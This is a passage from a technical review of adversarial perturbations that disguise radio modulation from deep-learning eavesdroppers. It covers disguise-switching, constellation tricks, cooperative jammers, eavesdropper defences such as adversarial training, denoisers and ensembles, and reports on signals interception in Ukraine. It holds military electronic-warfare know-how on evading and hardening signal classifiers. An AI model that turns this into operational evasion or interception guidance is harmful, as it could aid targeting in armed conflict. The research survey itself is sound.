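In Berian and colleagues' model, the eavesdropper and the intended receiver have the same channel and the same type of classifier, so an eavesdropper that knew the taps could apply the inverse and do equally well. They did not test this case.

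The eavesdropper may not need to steal the filter's taps. A five-tap filter acts on a signal like a direct path with four echoes, and radio engineers have long had blind equalisers, which estimate and remove echoes without knowing the transmitted data. One common type uses the constant amplitude of phase-shift keying. Berian and colleagues never change the taps during communication, so the eavesdropper has plenty of time to estimate them. The eavesdropper could also train its classifier on signals passed through many random filters. Berian and colleagues don't test either countermeasure, or a filter designed without a copy of the eavesdropper's classifier.

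### Changing the disguise regularly

Hoque and Rahbari tested what a persistent eavesdropper can learn about a fixed disguise. Their transmitter shifts its symbols so that they appear to belong to a higher-order scheme, and the receiver reverses the shift. The simulated signals used BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, with noise but no fading. Disguising the signals as 64-QAM barely changed the receiver's BER.

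The eavesdropper started with a recurrent network, which failed completely. It did better with a convolutional network of one layer, then two. When it added perturbed examples to its training data, it identified the modulation every time.

To prevent this, Hoque and Rahbari's transmitter switches among 25 disguises, made by combining five small neural networks with five ways of calculating a perturbation. The radios share the networks in advance. The transmitter tells the receiver which combination it is using by sending an unencrypted five-bit number, and the radios replace the whole pool from time to time. The eavesdropper again refined its classifier over four attempts, but each time the transmitter had already switched. Its accuracy started at 38% and stayed near 40%, still above the 25% expected from guessing among four schemes.

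This shows the value of changing the disguise, but a better eavesdropper could record all 25 combinations, sort the recordings by the openly transmitted number and train one classifier on the whole collection. Hoque and Rahbari also do not fully explain how the receiver can determine which shift to reverse before it has decoded the symbols. If each constellation point always moved by an agreed amount, the receiver could reverse the shifts, but the eavesdropper could also learn the fixed positions.

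### Sending a different constellation

He and Wang (2024), in *Anti-Modulation-Classification Transmitter Design Against Deep Learning Approaches*, still add a perturbation, but they optimise it within a general framework that accounts for both communication performance and security. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, a later paper Wang co-authored, drops the perturbation and has the transmitter send symbols from a different constellation. The transmitter needs no knowledge of the eavesdropper, because a signal with the statistics of 16-QAM should look like 16-QAM to any classifier.

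#### From few points to many

To disguise QPSK as 16-QAM, the transmitter divides the 16 points into four groups, one for each QPSK symbol. For every symbol, it picks a point at random from the corresponding group. The receiver demodulates the signal as 16-QAM and looks up which group each point belongs to.

If the transmitter uses all 16 points equally often, the disguise is statistically perfect. However, the smallest gap between points shrinks from 1.41 to 0.63, so the link can lose up to about 7 dB of its tolerance to noise while still carrying only two bits per symbol. The transmitter can trade some of the disguise for reliability by choosing the safer points more often. The paper sets this up as an optimisation problem:

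minimise log K − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), subject to BER ≤ η

Here M is the number of original symbols, K is the number of points in each group, and η is the highest acceptable bit error rate. pₘ lists the probabilities of the points in group m, and their entropy, H, measures how evenly the transmitter uses those points. For QPSK disguised as 16-QAM, the expression is zero when the transmitter uses all the points equally and 2 bits when it always uses the same point in each group.

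#### From many points to few

The opposite disguise encodes part of the message in how long each point is sent. For example, to disguise a scheme with eight symbols as one with five points, the transmitter assigns two symbols to each of the first four points and sends the point for one symbol period or two, depending on the symbol. It sends the fifth point between successive symbols that share a point, so that they don't run together.

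The average duration is 1.5 periods, so three bits per symbol become two bits per period, a loss of a third of the data rate. In return, the points are farther apart, so the link tolerates more noise. One misjudged symbol boundary would shift everything after it, so the receiver compares the possible ways to divide the whole frame into symbols and chooses the one that fits best.

The disguise leaves traces in a long recording. In this example, no point lasts more than two periods, whereas a stream of random symbols from five points would stay on the same point for a third period fairly often. According to the paper, the protection also weakens if the eavesdropper learns something about the mapping or the durations.

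#### Combining several antennas

A transmitter with several antennas can disguise the modulation without changing the receiver. Each antenna sends a different signal, and the signals add up to the intended constellation only at the receiver. To build 16-QAM, one antenna sends one of the four points ±1 ± j, where j marks the Q direction, and two others each send 2, −2, 2j or −2j. The point 3 + 3j, for example, is (1 + j) + 2 + 2j. Even an eavesdropper that separates the three signals sees only four-point constellations.

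The transmitter has to know the channel from each antenna to the receiver precisely to cancel the channels' effects beforehand. It also wastes power, because the antennas' signals partly cancel each other at the receiver. With three equally good channels, this design radiates three times the power that the same antennas would need if each sent a third of the 16-QAM signal. An eavesdropper in nearly the same direction as the receiver may also get the correct sum.

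The paper argues that an eavesdropper elsewhere cannot simply add the separated signals because it does not know their relative phases and strengths. But an eavesdropper that knows the design also knows the strengths, and since each four-point signal has only four possible orientations, it has only 64 combinations to try.

In the paper's simulations, these schemes resisted both neural networks and classifiers with hand-made features, an advantage over perturbations tuned to one network. However, they require a modified receiver or extra antennas, lower the data rate, or make the link less tolerant of noise.

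### A second emitter that hides the signal's presence

Kim and colleagues study a cooperative jammer, a friendly emitter that sends the perturbation while the transmitter sends its ordinary signal. In *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"*, the jammer is meant to make the eavesdropper's detector label a transmission as noise. The detector only distinguishes a known type of signal from noise, so the results concern hiding a signal's presence, not disguising its modulation.

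The jammer looks for the weakest perturbation that makes the detector label the signal "noise", up to a power limit that protects the intended receiver. For QPSK at an SNR of 3 dB, a perturbation 8 dB below the noise succeeded 65% of the time. The receiver's BER was 15%, nearly double the 8% or so that textbook theory gives without a jammer. The detector judged only 16 samples at a time. If its errors were independent, it would miss ten blocks in a row only about once in 75 attempts, so it would probably detect a longer transmission.

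Gaussian noise from the jammer did not hide the signals. In one case it made a 16-QAM signal easier to detect, presumably because the eavesdropper received more power. A detector that measures only energy might likewise pick up a transmission that the perturbation hides from a neural network.

A separate emitter can be placed near the eavesdropper. Kim and colleagues moved one from a point equally far from the eavesdropper and the receiver to a point three times closer to the eavesdropper. With their path-loss exponent of 2.8, the perturbation then arrives about 13 dB stronger at the eavesdropper than at the receiver. The emitter needed less power to fool the detector and could do so more often without causing further errors at the receiver. The approach also worked on a simulated 5G signal with error correction.

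#### Several antennas

*Adversarial Machine Learning for NextG Covert Communications Using Multiple Antennas* (2022) extends the jammer to several antennas whose channels to the eavesdropper fade differently. The best method was to pick the antenna with the strongest channel for each sample, which fooled the detector more often than dividing the power among the antennas or using one antenna for the whole block. Adding antennas improved concealment and lowered the receiver's BER, because the jammer needed less power.

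With independent Rayleigh fading, the better of two channels has on average 1.8 dB more power than a single channel, and the best of four has 3.2 dB more. To exploit this, the jammer needs the strength of every channel to the eavesdropper at every sample, which it cannot measure if the eavesdropper is passive.

A reflecting surface could serve a similar purpose. In *Covert Communications via Adversarial Machine Learning and Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (2021), the transmitter perturbs its own signal and adjusts a panel of controllable reflectors to limit the harm to the receiver. This design also assumes that the transmitter knows all the channels.

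#### Why synchronisation matters

In these studies, the jammer has the transmitted symbols and sends a perturbation aligned with them. In practice, the transmitter would have to share its data with the jammer before transmitting it, and the jammer would have to allow for the difference between the two signals' travel times to the eavesdropper. Approximate positions may be enough for timing, because a signal travels hundreds of metres between samples at 800,000 samples a second.

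Phase is much harder to align. At 300 MHz the wavelength is one metre, so a half-metre change in the difference between the two paths inverts the perturbation relative to the signal. A calculated perturbation would then push the classifier towards the correct label. The emitters' clocks also drift apart, and a difference of two parts per million rotates the perturbation's phase by 35° over a slice of 128 samples and inverts the perturbation within a millisecond.

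An emitter without synchronisation has to use a universal perturbation, like the one in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*. This perturbation needs more power, and the extra power also reaches the intended receiver.

### Conventional concealment

Older methods mostly act before classification, by making the signal harder to detect or record. In military radio, "low probability of interception" usually refers to this kind of protection. *Low-Interception Waveform* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar name for adversarial examples that prevent recognition of the modulation.

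| Method | Step it mainly hinders | What the radios need | When it is better than a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power | Detection | A link with power to spare | The eavesdropper receives the signal more weakly than the intended receiver |
| Directional antenna | Detection | The direction of the receiver | The eavesdropper is outside the beam |
| Spread spectrum | Detection | A shared code and a wide band | Bandwidth is available and the eavesdropper is not too close |
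| Frequency hopping | Tuning and recording | A shared hopping sequence and synchronised clocks | The eavesdropper can record only a narrow band |
| Frequent modulation changes | Classification and demodulation | A shared schedule or encrypted notices | The eavesdropper classifies slowly |

Lowering the power can be very effective, because even the best classifiers usually fail on a signal ten times weaker than the noise. A transmitter that cuts its power tenfold can keep the same energy per bit by sending data ten times more slowly. Hiding the signal completely is harder. Kim and colleagues cite the square-root law, under which the total power a transmitter can use without detection grows only with the square root of the number of symbols. For a message four times as long, it can use twice the total power, or half as much per symbol.

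In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies the message by a much faster code, which spreads the signal's power over a wider band. The receiver multiplies by the same code to undo the spreading. If the band is 100 times as wide, this raises the SNR by 20 dB, so a link that works at an SNR of 10 dB can receive the signal at −10 dB. An eavesdropper without the code may not notice the signal. But one close enough to receive it 20 dB more strongly than the intended receiver does would still have a clear signal to classify, and a perturbation could help in that case.

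Frequency hopping gives the modulation only limited protection. A radio that hops 100 times a second stays on each frequency for 10 milliseconds. At 100,000 symbols a second and 8 samples per symbol, each hop contains 62 full slices of 128 samples. An eavesdropper that records the whole band can classify every hop separately, so hopping works mainly against narrowband receivers and jammers that have to follow the signal.

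Frequently changing the modulation has the same weakness, because the eavesdropper can classify each packet separately from a fraction of a millisecond of signal. The radios can instead keep the modulation and secretly change which bits each point represents. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* describes an earlier scheme that does this for every packet, and reports that it gives better protection only with high-order modulation. QPSK has only 24 ways to assign bit pairs to its four points, so an eavesdropper can try them all, but 16-QAM has about 21 trillion possible assignments, too many for an eavesdropper to test for each packet even if it has identified the modulation.

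## How the eavesdropper can harden its classifier

An eavesdropper that expects perturbed signals can train its classifier differently, let it reject doubtful signals, clean the signals first, or combine several classifiers. Each of these can make deception harder. How much they help depends heavily on whether the transmitting side knows about them, and many experiments cover only the case where it does not.

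### Training on many noise levels

The eavesdropper's simplest option is to train its classifier on noisier signals, which requires no perturbed examples. Hameed and colleagues tested classifiers at SNRs they were not trained for, and found that those trained at 0 or 10 dB resisted perturbations better than one trained at 20 dB. They attribute this to noise scattering the training signals, which forces the network to place its decision boundaries farther from each signal. A perturbation of limited size may then fail to push a signal across a boundary.

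Hameed and colleagues then replaced the separate classifiers for each SNR with a single one trained on about 272,000 slices at 21 SNRs from −20 to 20 dB. With the slices in random order, accuracy rose to around 95% on unperturbed signals and improved on perturbed ones. They attribute the improvement mostly to the roughly twentyfold increase in training data, although the decision tree's accuracy barely improved with the same data.

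Curriculum learning, in which training begins with the 20 dB signals and gradually adds noisier ones, further improved accuracy on perturbed signals. The eavesdropper could then identify the modulation more than 60% of the time even under the "oracle" perturbation, which the transmitter could calculate only if it knew the noise in the eavesdropper's receiver. An ordinary perturbation of the same size had cut the original classifier's average accuracy to 33% at an SNR of 20 dB.

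The transmitter can respond to the retraining with a stronger perturbation. In the simulations, this lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy again. But with 64-QAM, the intended receiver made many more errors unless the transmitter also lowered the code rate to 1/2, which cut the data rate by a quarter.

### Training on perturbed signals

Adversarial training adds perturbed signals to the training data, with their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, which in the notation used for PGD is

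min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, sᵢ) ]

The transmitter seeks the perturbation δᵢ that maximizes the loss on training signal i, while the eavesdropper seeks weights θ that minimize the loss under those perturbations. For each batch of training signals, the software runs PGD against the current weights to find the perturbations, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed batch better. With ten PGD steps, each weight adjustment takes eleven backward passes instead of one.

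McClintick, Harer and colleagues (2022) applied the method to this very problem in *Countering Physical Eavesdropper Evasion with Adversarial Training*.

The limit ε is hard to choose. The transmitter can exceed it by using more power if it is too small, but the training examples contradict each other if it is too large. At an SPR of 14 dB, for example, a perturbation can turn 16-QAM into valid 64-QAM. The network would have to learn to label the result 16-QAM, which reduces its accuracy on ordinary signals.

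Zhang and colleagues address this by giving every training signal its own perturbation limit, which starts small and grows only while the network still labels the perturbed signal correctly. Signals near a decision boundary therefore keep a small limit. Zhang and colleagues also soften each label as the limit grows, for example by giving the true scheme a probability of about 0.8 instead of 1 and spreading the rest over the other schemes. At a PNR of −10 dB and an SNR of 10 dB (an SPR of 20 dB), a network trained this way was 17 percentage points more accurate than one trained with random noise and uniformly softened labels.

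#### A classifier for each perturbation strength

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) describes a defense that uses several classifiers, each trained on perturbations of a different strength, ε. Another network estimates how strongly an incoming signal is perturbed, if at all, and the receiver uses the classifier trained for that strength. The paper reports accuracy 30 to 50% higher than with conventional adversarial training.

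They studied a third party attacking a friendly receiver, but an eavesdropper could use the same design. A transmitter that knew about it could also attack the network that estimates the perturbation's strength. If that network mistook a strong perturbation for a weak one, the eavesdropper would pick the wrong classifier.

#### Learning to adapt

A network trained on one kind of perturbation may fail on another. Owfi and colleagues try to solve this with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly. Each training task uses perturbations from one method and one surrogate network. The algorithm first adapts the weights to the task with a small step:

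θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), using one part of the task's data

It then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on the rest of the data and changes the starting weights θ to reduce that loss. After many tasks, a few small updates to θ produce a good classifier for a new kind of perturbation.

Owfi and colleagues paired each of five perturbation methods with each of 11 network designs, then trained on 50 of the 55 combinations and tested on the other five. The training signals came from RML2016.10a and the test signals from RML2018.01a, limited to the seven modulation schemes found in both. The table shows error rates on perturbed signals. Random guessing would give an error rate of 85.7%.

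| Original training | No adaptation | Fine-tuned on 10 labelled signals per scheme | Fine-tuned with domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed signals | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

Domain adaptation also uses unlabelled signals from the new dataset. An extra network learns to identify which dataset a signal came from, while the classifier learns features that make this impossible, so that what it learned from the old data also applies to the new data.

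Meta-learning clearly helped, but the test perturbations were less new than "unseen" suggests. Each perturbation method appears in 11 combinations of method and network, so holding out five combinations leaves every method in the training data and guarantees only that the held-out pairings are new.

An eavesdropper also has trouble getting the labelled signals. Owfi and colleagues take them from pilot signals, whose content the receiver knows in advance. An eavesdropper would have to work out the labels for itself, perhaps by analysing old recordings.

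### Rejecting suspicious signals

Zhang and colleagues' rejection system in *Countermeasures* checks the output of the 2016 network's last feature layer for perturbed signals. They chose this layer because a perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer and is largest at the end, where random noise of the same power has a much smaller effect.

This output goes to a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that compares a new example with selected training examples, called support vectors. For each modulation scheme, it calculates a score

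S(ζ) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖ζ − ζᵢ‖²) + b

Here ζ is the list of features from the network and ζᵢ is a support vector, which is one of the training examples. yᵢ is +1 if that example belongs to the scheme and −1 otherwise, while αᵢ and b come from training. The exponential makes nearby examples count far more than distant ones. With γ = 0.01, an example at a squared distance of 10 gets 90% of its full weight, and one at 500 gets less than 1%. A signal whose features are far from all the training examples therefore gets a low score for every scheme. The system rejects a signal if its highest score is below a threshold.

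Zhang and colleagues trained the underlying network with added noise and slightly softened labels to make it less overconfident. They estimate that with this training, the smallest change per I or Q value that could alter the SVM's decision averaged 0.00167, up from 0.00113. The transmitter would need about 3.4 dB more power to make the larger change.

#### The hybrid defence

The later hybrid defence by Zhang and colleagues keeps the SVM but trains the network on perturbed signals, each with its own perturbation limit. This training separates the modulation schemes into clearer clusters in the last feature layer, leaving more space between them where the SVM can reject a signal. At a PNR of −10 dB, the hybrid defence scored about 12 points higher than the earlier rejection system.

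That score counts rejections as successes, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the additional successes were rejections. If all of them were, the eavesdropper would detect more deception but would not identify the modulation of any more signals. They also describe their data as real radio signals, but they used the synthetic dataset RML2016.10a.

Their figures for unperturbed signals are also hard to interpret. They report an accuracy of 74.5% for the unprotected network and 78.7% for the hybrid defence, but the defence rejects 10% of these signals. The 78.7% may cover only the signals it accepted, in which case the defence correctly labelled about 71% of all the signals, slightly fewer than the unprotected network.

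#### False alarms

A false rejection rate of 10% can make most alarms false when few signals are perturbed. If ten of 1,000 intercepted signals are perturbed, the system wrongly rejects about 99 of the other 990, so more than 90% of its alarms are false even if it catches all ten. Repeated rejections of one station's signals are more informative, because the eavesdropper can look for a common cause. A transmitter can reduce the risk of repeated rejections by perturbing only its important messages.

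### Cleaning the signal before classification

To train the denoising network that they place in front of the classifier, Liu and colleagues mix a clean signal x with random noise n:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·n

At t = 1 the mixture is pure signal and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The denoiser takes xₜ and t and estimates x. Training minimises the squared error divided by (1 − t)², so errors count for more when the mixture is nearly clean. Training uses no perturbed signals. The denoiser is meant to learn what real signals look like and move any input towards the nearest plausible one.

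During interception, the eavesdropper must choose a starting value of t, which represents the signal's assumed noise level. The lower this value, the more the denoiser changes the signal. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at four settings.

| Signal | t = 0.70 | t = 0.80 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 37.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.4% |
| PGD, weakest | 39.0% | 45.0% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
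| PGD, strongest | 36.7% | 38.6% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| MIM, strongest | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| C&W, strongest | 36.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

At t = 0.70, the classifier does about equally badly on unperturbed signals and on those perturbed with PGD, because the denoiser has removed much of what distinguishes the modulation schemes. Liu and colleagues recommend 0.85 as a compromise. They chose it after seeing results like these, so it may work less well against perturbations they didn't test. Even at 0.85, an eavesdropper that denoises every signal loses at least ten percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed signals compared with the mildest setting.

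A classifier adversarially trained with PGD identified about 63.5% of the unperturbed signals and at most about 35% of those perturbed with PGD, the method it had trained on. The denoiser did better on both kinds of signal. It also took 1.2 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training, though either time is short enough for an eavesdropper that trains its classifier once.

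The denoiser and adversarial training differed most against DeepFool and C&W. Under the strongest versions of these attacks, accuracy was 60.1% and 61.3% with the denoiser but only 30.2% and 32.1% with adversarial training. This comparison is probably unfair to adversarial training, because accuracy does not measure how much power an attack needs. Both attacks use only as much power as they need, so a hardened classifier may force them to use more even if they still mislead it.

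### Combining several classifiers

A perturbation calculated for one network often works less well on another. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that perturbations lost some of their effect when the target network had a different number of layers, different filter sizes, or even just different random initial weights. An eavesdropper can exploit this by using several networks at once.

*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021) combines networks that differ in both design and input. Some take I/Q samples and others take the signal's Fourier transform. All of them train on extra copies of each signal with random noise added. The receiver averages the probabilities that the networks give to each modulation scheme and picks the scheme with the highest average.

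Suppose the eavesdropper classifies a QPSK signal by averaging the outputs of four networks. Three give QPSK a probability of 0.7 and PAM4 0.2, while a perturbation makes the fourth give QPSK 0.05 and PAM4 0.9. The averages are 0.54 for QPSK and 0.38 for PAM4, so the combined answer is still correct. If the perturbation misled two of the networks this badly, PAM4 would have the higher average.

Sahay and colleagues report substantially better accuracy than with other defences when the attacker knows neither the networks nor the form of their input. They tested four modulation schemes from each of two RadioML datasets. This task is easy without a perturbation, as the individual networks identified between 92% and 99.7% of the unperturbed signals.

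Averaging gives much less protection against a transmitter that knows every network in the combination. The average is a smooth function of the signal, so the transmitter can calculate its gradient just as it would for a single network.

The eavesdropper can make its classifier less predictable by keeping a large pool of networks, choosing a few at random for each signal and replacing them from time to time. Hoque and Rahbari's transmitter changes its disguises in a similar way, but it has to tell the intended receiver which one it is using. The eavesdropper can keep its choice secret because it has nobody to coordinate with. Training and running more networks takes more computing time.

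#### Looking at time and frequency together

In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay change only the form of the classifier's input. Their eavesdropper identifies transmitters rather than modulation schemes. It decides whether a Wi-Fi signal came from one of five trusted devices or one of 25 others. The signals are real recordings, made over four days for training and on a fifth for testing, but the researchers simulated the eavesdropper and the perturbations.

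The eavesdropper can use a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts each slice of 256 samples into 12 overlapping windows and calculates a spectrum for each. This gives 600 numbers that record which frequencies are present and when. Without a perturbation, this eavesdropper was right about 88% of the time, almost the same as the intended receiver. PGD perturbations reduced an ordinary eavesdropper's accuracy to 20%, far worse than guessing between two labels. The eavesdropper using the transform kept an accuracy of about 60% when its network had the same hidden layers as the one used to calculate the perturbation, and about 80% when its network had a different design. A single spectrum of the whole slice gave much less protection, with accuracy up to 60 percentage points lower.

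Yuan and Sahay attribute this to the perturbation's energy being mostly at high or low frequencies in their data, while the classifier relied mainly on those in between. They prove that a perturbation has little effect on frequencies far from its own. With their type of window, the leakage is about 1% of the peak three standard deviations of the window function away.

They suggest that the method could also classify modulation but do not test this. That would probably be harder, because a transmitter can confine its perturbation to the signal's own band, which the classifier has to analyze.

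### When the transmitter knows about the defence

A defence can appear strong only because the transmitter in the experiment wasn't designed to evade it. The clearest example is the system Sahay and colleagues proposed in 2021, which Zhang and colleagues later compared with their own hybrid defence. It combines adversarial training with an autoencoder, and treats a signal as perturbed if the autoencoder's reconstruction differs too much from it.

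Zhang and colleagues calculated perturbations to get past both the classifier and the autoencoder. As long as the classifier gave the correct label, they used each PGD step to try to change it. Once the label was wrong, they used the following steps to reduce the reconstruction error until the autoencoder no longer raised an alarm. The detector's accuracy fell to 10%. They had set it to reject 10% of unperturbed signals, so it was apparently no more likely to reject a perturbed signal than an ordinary one.

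They tested their own defence against an attacker with the same level of knowledge. They computed the perturbation from gradients through both the SVM and the network, and stopped the search early only when a wrong label scored higher than both the true label and rejection. That makes their results more convincing than most, though PGD may not be the best way to defeat an SVM. When the features are far from every support vector, the exponentials in the score and their slopes are close to zero, so PGD has little gradient to follow.

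The intended receiver's error rate changed with the eavesdropper's training, which suggests that Hameed and colleagues also recalculated their perturbations for the retrained eavesdropper. Outdated perturbations therefore probably don't fully explain their result of more than 60%.

Other defences have not been tested against perturbations that take the defence into account. Sahay and colleagues designed their combination of networks for an attacker that does not know it, and Owfi and colleagues used perturbations calculated on surrogates. Liu and colleagues describe no such test of their denoiser. It processes a signal in a single pass, so a transmitter with a copy could calculate the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together. The autoencoder's failure is a good reason to expect that this attack would make accuracy much lower.

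Yuan and Sahay tested both situations. When the transmitter knew about the time-frequency method, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell steadily to a low level as the perturbation grew stronger. Even this test may underestimate what the transmitter can do, because the transmitter perturbed the 600 time-frequency values and then converted them back into a signal. Since the windows overlap, an arbitrary set of values usually does not correspond exactly to any signal, so the conversion loses part of the perturbation. The transmitter could avoid this loss by calculating the gradient with respect to the signal's samples.

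Tests in which the transmitter has full knowledge show how a defence performs in the worst case. A real transmitter will often know less, and an eavesdropper can benefit from keeping its method secret. But the eavesdropper can't be sure the secret will last, and it may not notice when the transmitter has learned the method, because a successful deception looks like an ordinary classification.

### Recording first and analysing later

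In nearly all these experiments, the classifier must identify the modulation from one short slice of signal, usually 128 samples. Hameed and colleagues justify this by noting that identifying the modulation is only the eavesdropper's first step, before it decodes the message or interferes with it. But the transmitter cannot change its perturbation once the signal is sent. An eavesdropper that records the signal can therefore try any number of filters, starting points and classifiers on it, including ones that did not exist at the time of transmission.

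A longer recording also lets the eavesdropper take a majority vote across slices, which helps if the classifier's errors are independent. In that case, a classifier that is right on 60% of slices would be right about 98% of the time when 101 slices vote, and recording them takes only 16 milliseconds at 800,000 samples a second. But the errors from a calculated perturbation are not independent. Hameed and colleagues' original classifier mislabelled 98% of the perturbed 8PSK slices at an SNR of 20 dB, and a vote among those answers would usually confirm the mistake, so the eavesdropper needs methods that fail in different ways.

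The eavesdropper can demodulate the recording under each candidate scheme and check the resulting bits for an error-correcting code. In the (7,4) Hamming code, every seven-bit block must satisfy three parity checks. On average, one in eight blocks of random bits passes all three. With the right demodulator and 1% of the bits wrong, about 93% of blocks pass. The difference is clear after 100 blocks, which take 3.5 milliseconds to send using QPSK at 100,000 symbols a second. The eavesdropper has to know or guess the code and try seven possible starting positions. The transmitter can prevent the check by encrypting the bits after adding the code instead of before.

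The technique's most serious weakness against a patient eavesdropper is probably that the constellation itself is much harder to hide. The intended receiver has no information about the perturbation, so most symbols have to stay closer to their correct points than to any others. An eavesdropper that filters the signal and corrects its timing and frequency will see the same clusters if its reception is good enough. With thousands of symbols, it could compare the recording with each candidate constellation by likelihood, without a neural network. The perturbation would then act mostly like moderate extra noise.

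The eavesdropper can also use offline analysis to improve its later fast classifications. Once it has identified the modulation of some recordings, it can use them as labelled examples to adapt its classifier. Owfi and colleagues needed only five examples per scheme and less than half a second of computing to adapt their meta-trained network to new conditions. The transmitter can respond by changing its perturbation regularly, so that the eavesdropper's examples go out of date.

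An eavesdropper that has to act during the transmission cannot use the slower defenses. A jammer following a radio that changes frequency every 10 milliseconds has to detect the signal, identify its modulation and respond within a fraction of that time. It can run a denoiser or a few networks if its hardware is fast enough, but it cannot wait half a second for retraining or wait for an analyst to examine the constellation.

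## What the technique is worth on a battlefield

Perturbing a signal protects it only from an enemy that relies on an automatic modulation label. Public reports from Ukraine suggest that much of the interception there does not rely on one. Forces locate signals and listen to conversations, which they can do without a classifier.

### How forces intercept radio traffic now

A direction finder measures the bearing a signal comes from, and bearings from different sites cross at the transmitter. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, give three sites per sector as the ideal. Two bearings cross somewhere even if both are wrong, and a third provides a check. Ukraine lacked the people and equipment for three sites during most of 2022 and early 2023, so it used two and got less precise locations. An error of 1° shifts a bearing sideways by 175 metres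 at 10 km, so somebody usually still has to look for the target.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone teams are smoking Russian tanks in their dugouts* describes a drone team working with Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps near the town of Lyman. The team reported using radio location and aerial reconnaissance to find and attack four tanks and seven infantry fighting vehicles in underground shelters. A parked vehicle with a cold engine is hard to spot even with a thermal camera. A few weeks earlier, when fog had cut visibility for ordinary drone cameras to about 50 yards, the team had used radio location against seven moving armoured vehicles. The numbers are the team's own, but they show that it needed the radio signals to work out where to search.

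Other units combine many weak clues. *Ha kész a torta, szólunk a drónosoknak, hogy öljétek meg őket* (Győri, 2026) reports on a visit to a radio intelligence unit in Kramatorsk, where analysts layer signals and other traces of Russian soldiers on a digital map. They call the finished map a "cake" and pass it to drone crews.

Listening to speech also remains useful, and a person who can hear intelligible speech doesn't need software to identify the modulation. Kullab (2024), in *Ukraine decodes Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’ chatter to save lives*, describes soldiers in a basement who listen through headphones to antennas hidden in trees. One of them heard an order to "brew five Chinese tea bags", understood it to mean five Chinese-made artillery shells, and warned the targeted unit.

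An eavesdropper can also obtain the radio itself. *Ukrainian scouts used a captured Russian soldier's radio to gather intelligence* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that the scouts did so for four days. A captured radio demodulates the signal correctly even if the perturbation would fool a classifier, and it may also hold the encryption keys. Captured keys might explain a claim in *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 study by the British defence institute RUSI, that Russia was apparently decrypting, in real time, Ukrainian Motorola radio traffic protected by 256-bit encryption. Armada International, a defence magazine that examined such claims, quotes a guide that calls this encryption "virtually impenetrable", so stolen keys seem more likely than a broken cipher.

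Russia locates transmitters as well. McGovern (2025), a US Army captain, writes in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, an article on controlling radio emissions, that Russian direction finders have identified drone control stations for artillery to hit. In January 2026 a Ukrainian regiment said it had destroyed an Artikul-S, a fixed Russian station for detecting communications and command networks. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces destroy rare Russian signals intelligence system* (2026), the station's basic equipment consists of a direction-finding antenna array, digital receivers and remotely controlled hardware and software.

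### Learned classifiers on sale and in service

Companies sell learned signal classifiers. DeepSig, whose team made the RadioML datasets, announced version 4.0 of its OmniSIG software in July 2026. RF Globalnet's *DeepSig Unveils A New Way To See Signals* describes a transformer network that detects and classifies signals, support for eight more receivers, and uses ranging from laboratories to field operations. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and names no military customer. Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions* covers a similar product from DroneShield, which says its RfAI-3 engine identifies drone signals even when they are not in a catalogue. Both descriptions come from the vendors, and neither shows how well the product works against a transmitter trying to deceive it.

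There is less evidence for military use. The US Army is buying a backpack receiver called the Terrestrial Layer System Manpack, and in December 2024 it planned to give it to every combat brigade. *This new tool lets brigades ‘see’ their electronic warfare footprint* (South, 2024) lists its functions as surveying frequencies, collecting signals, finding their direction, detecting electronic attacks and displaying the results. None of these requires a learned modulation classifier, though the software could include one. The Army has requested $444 million for electronic warfare and signals intelligence in its 2027 budget (Munoz, *Pentagon budget 2027*). According to HigherGov, a website that summarises government spending plans, part of the manpack's funding pays for rapid reprogramming to respond to changing enemy signals.

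That reprogramming matters because many systems compare received signals with a stored library. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that when a US unit met a signal missing from its library, developing a countermeasure could take months in the past. A perturbation that made a familiar signal look unfamiliar could be valuable against such a system. But the system can also match a signal's frequency, width and timing, which a perturbation leaves mostly unchanged.

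The best argument for the technique is that interception is becoming more automatic. Watling and Sylvia propose spreading software-defined radios throughout an army, with roughly one per platoon for electronic warfare. The radios would detect and record waveforms of interest and send those recordings back first, because the network cannot carry everything. If a classifier in one of these radios mislabeled a signal, the recording might never reach an analyst who could defeat the perturbation with slower, offline methods.

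### Research without a known combat use

Military institutions take part in the research. Wen and three colleagues, who designed the perturbation that survives filtering, all work at China's National University of Defense Technology, though China's civilian natural science foundation helped fund their work. They name military signal reconnaissance among the uses of modulation classification. In the United States, Sandler and colleagues did their over-the-air test under a Navy contract.

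Neither project is evidence that a force uses the technique. The reports from Ukraine discussed above do not describe any unit perturbing its signals to mislead a classifier. That is weak evidence against secret programmes, since a force that used the method would want to hide it. The public evidence for the technique therefore comes from experiments.

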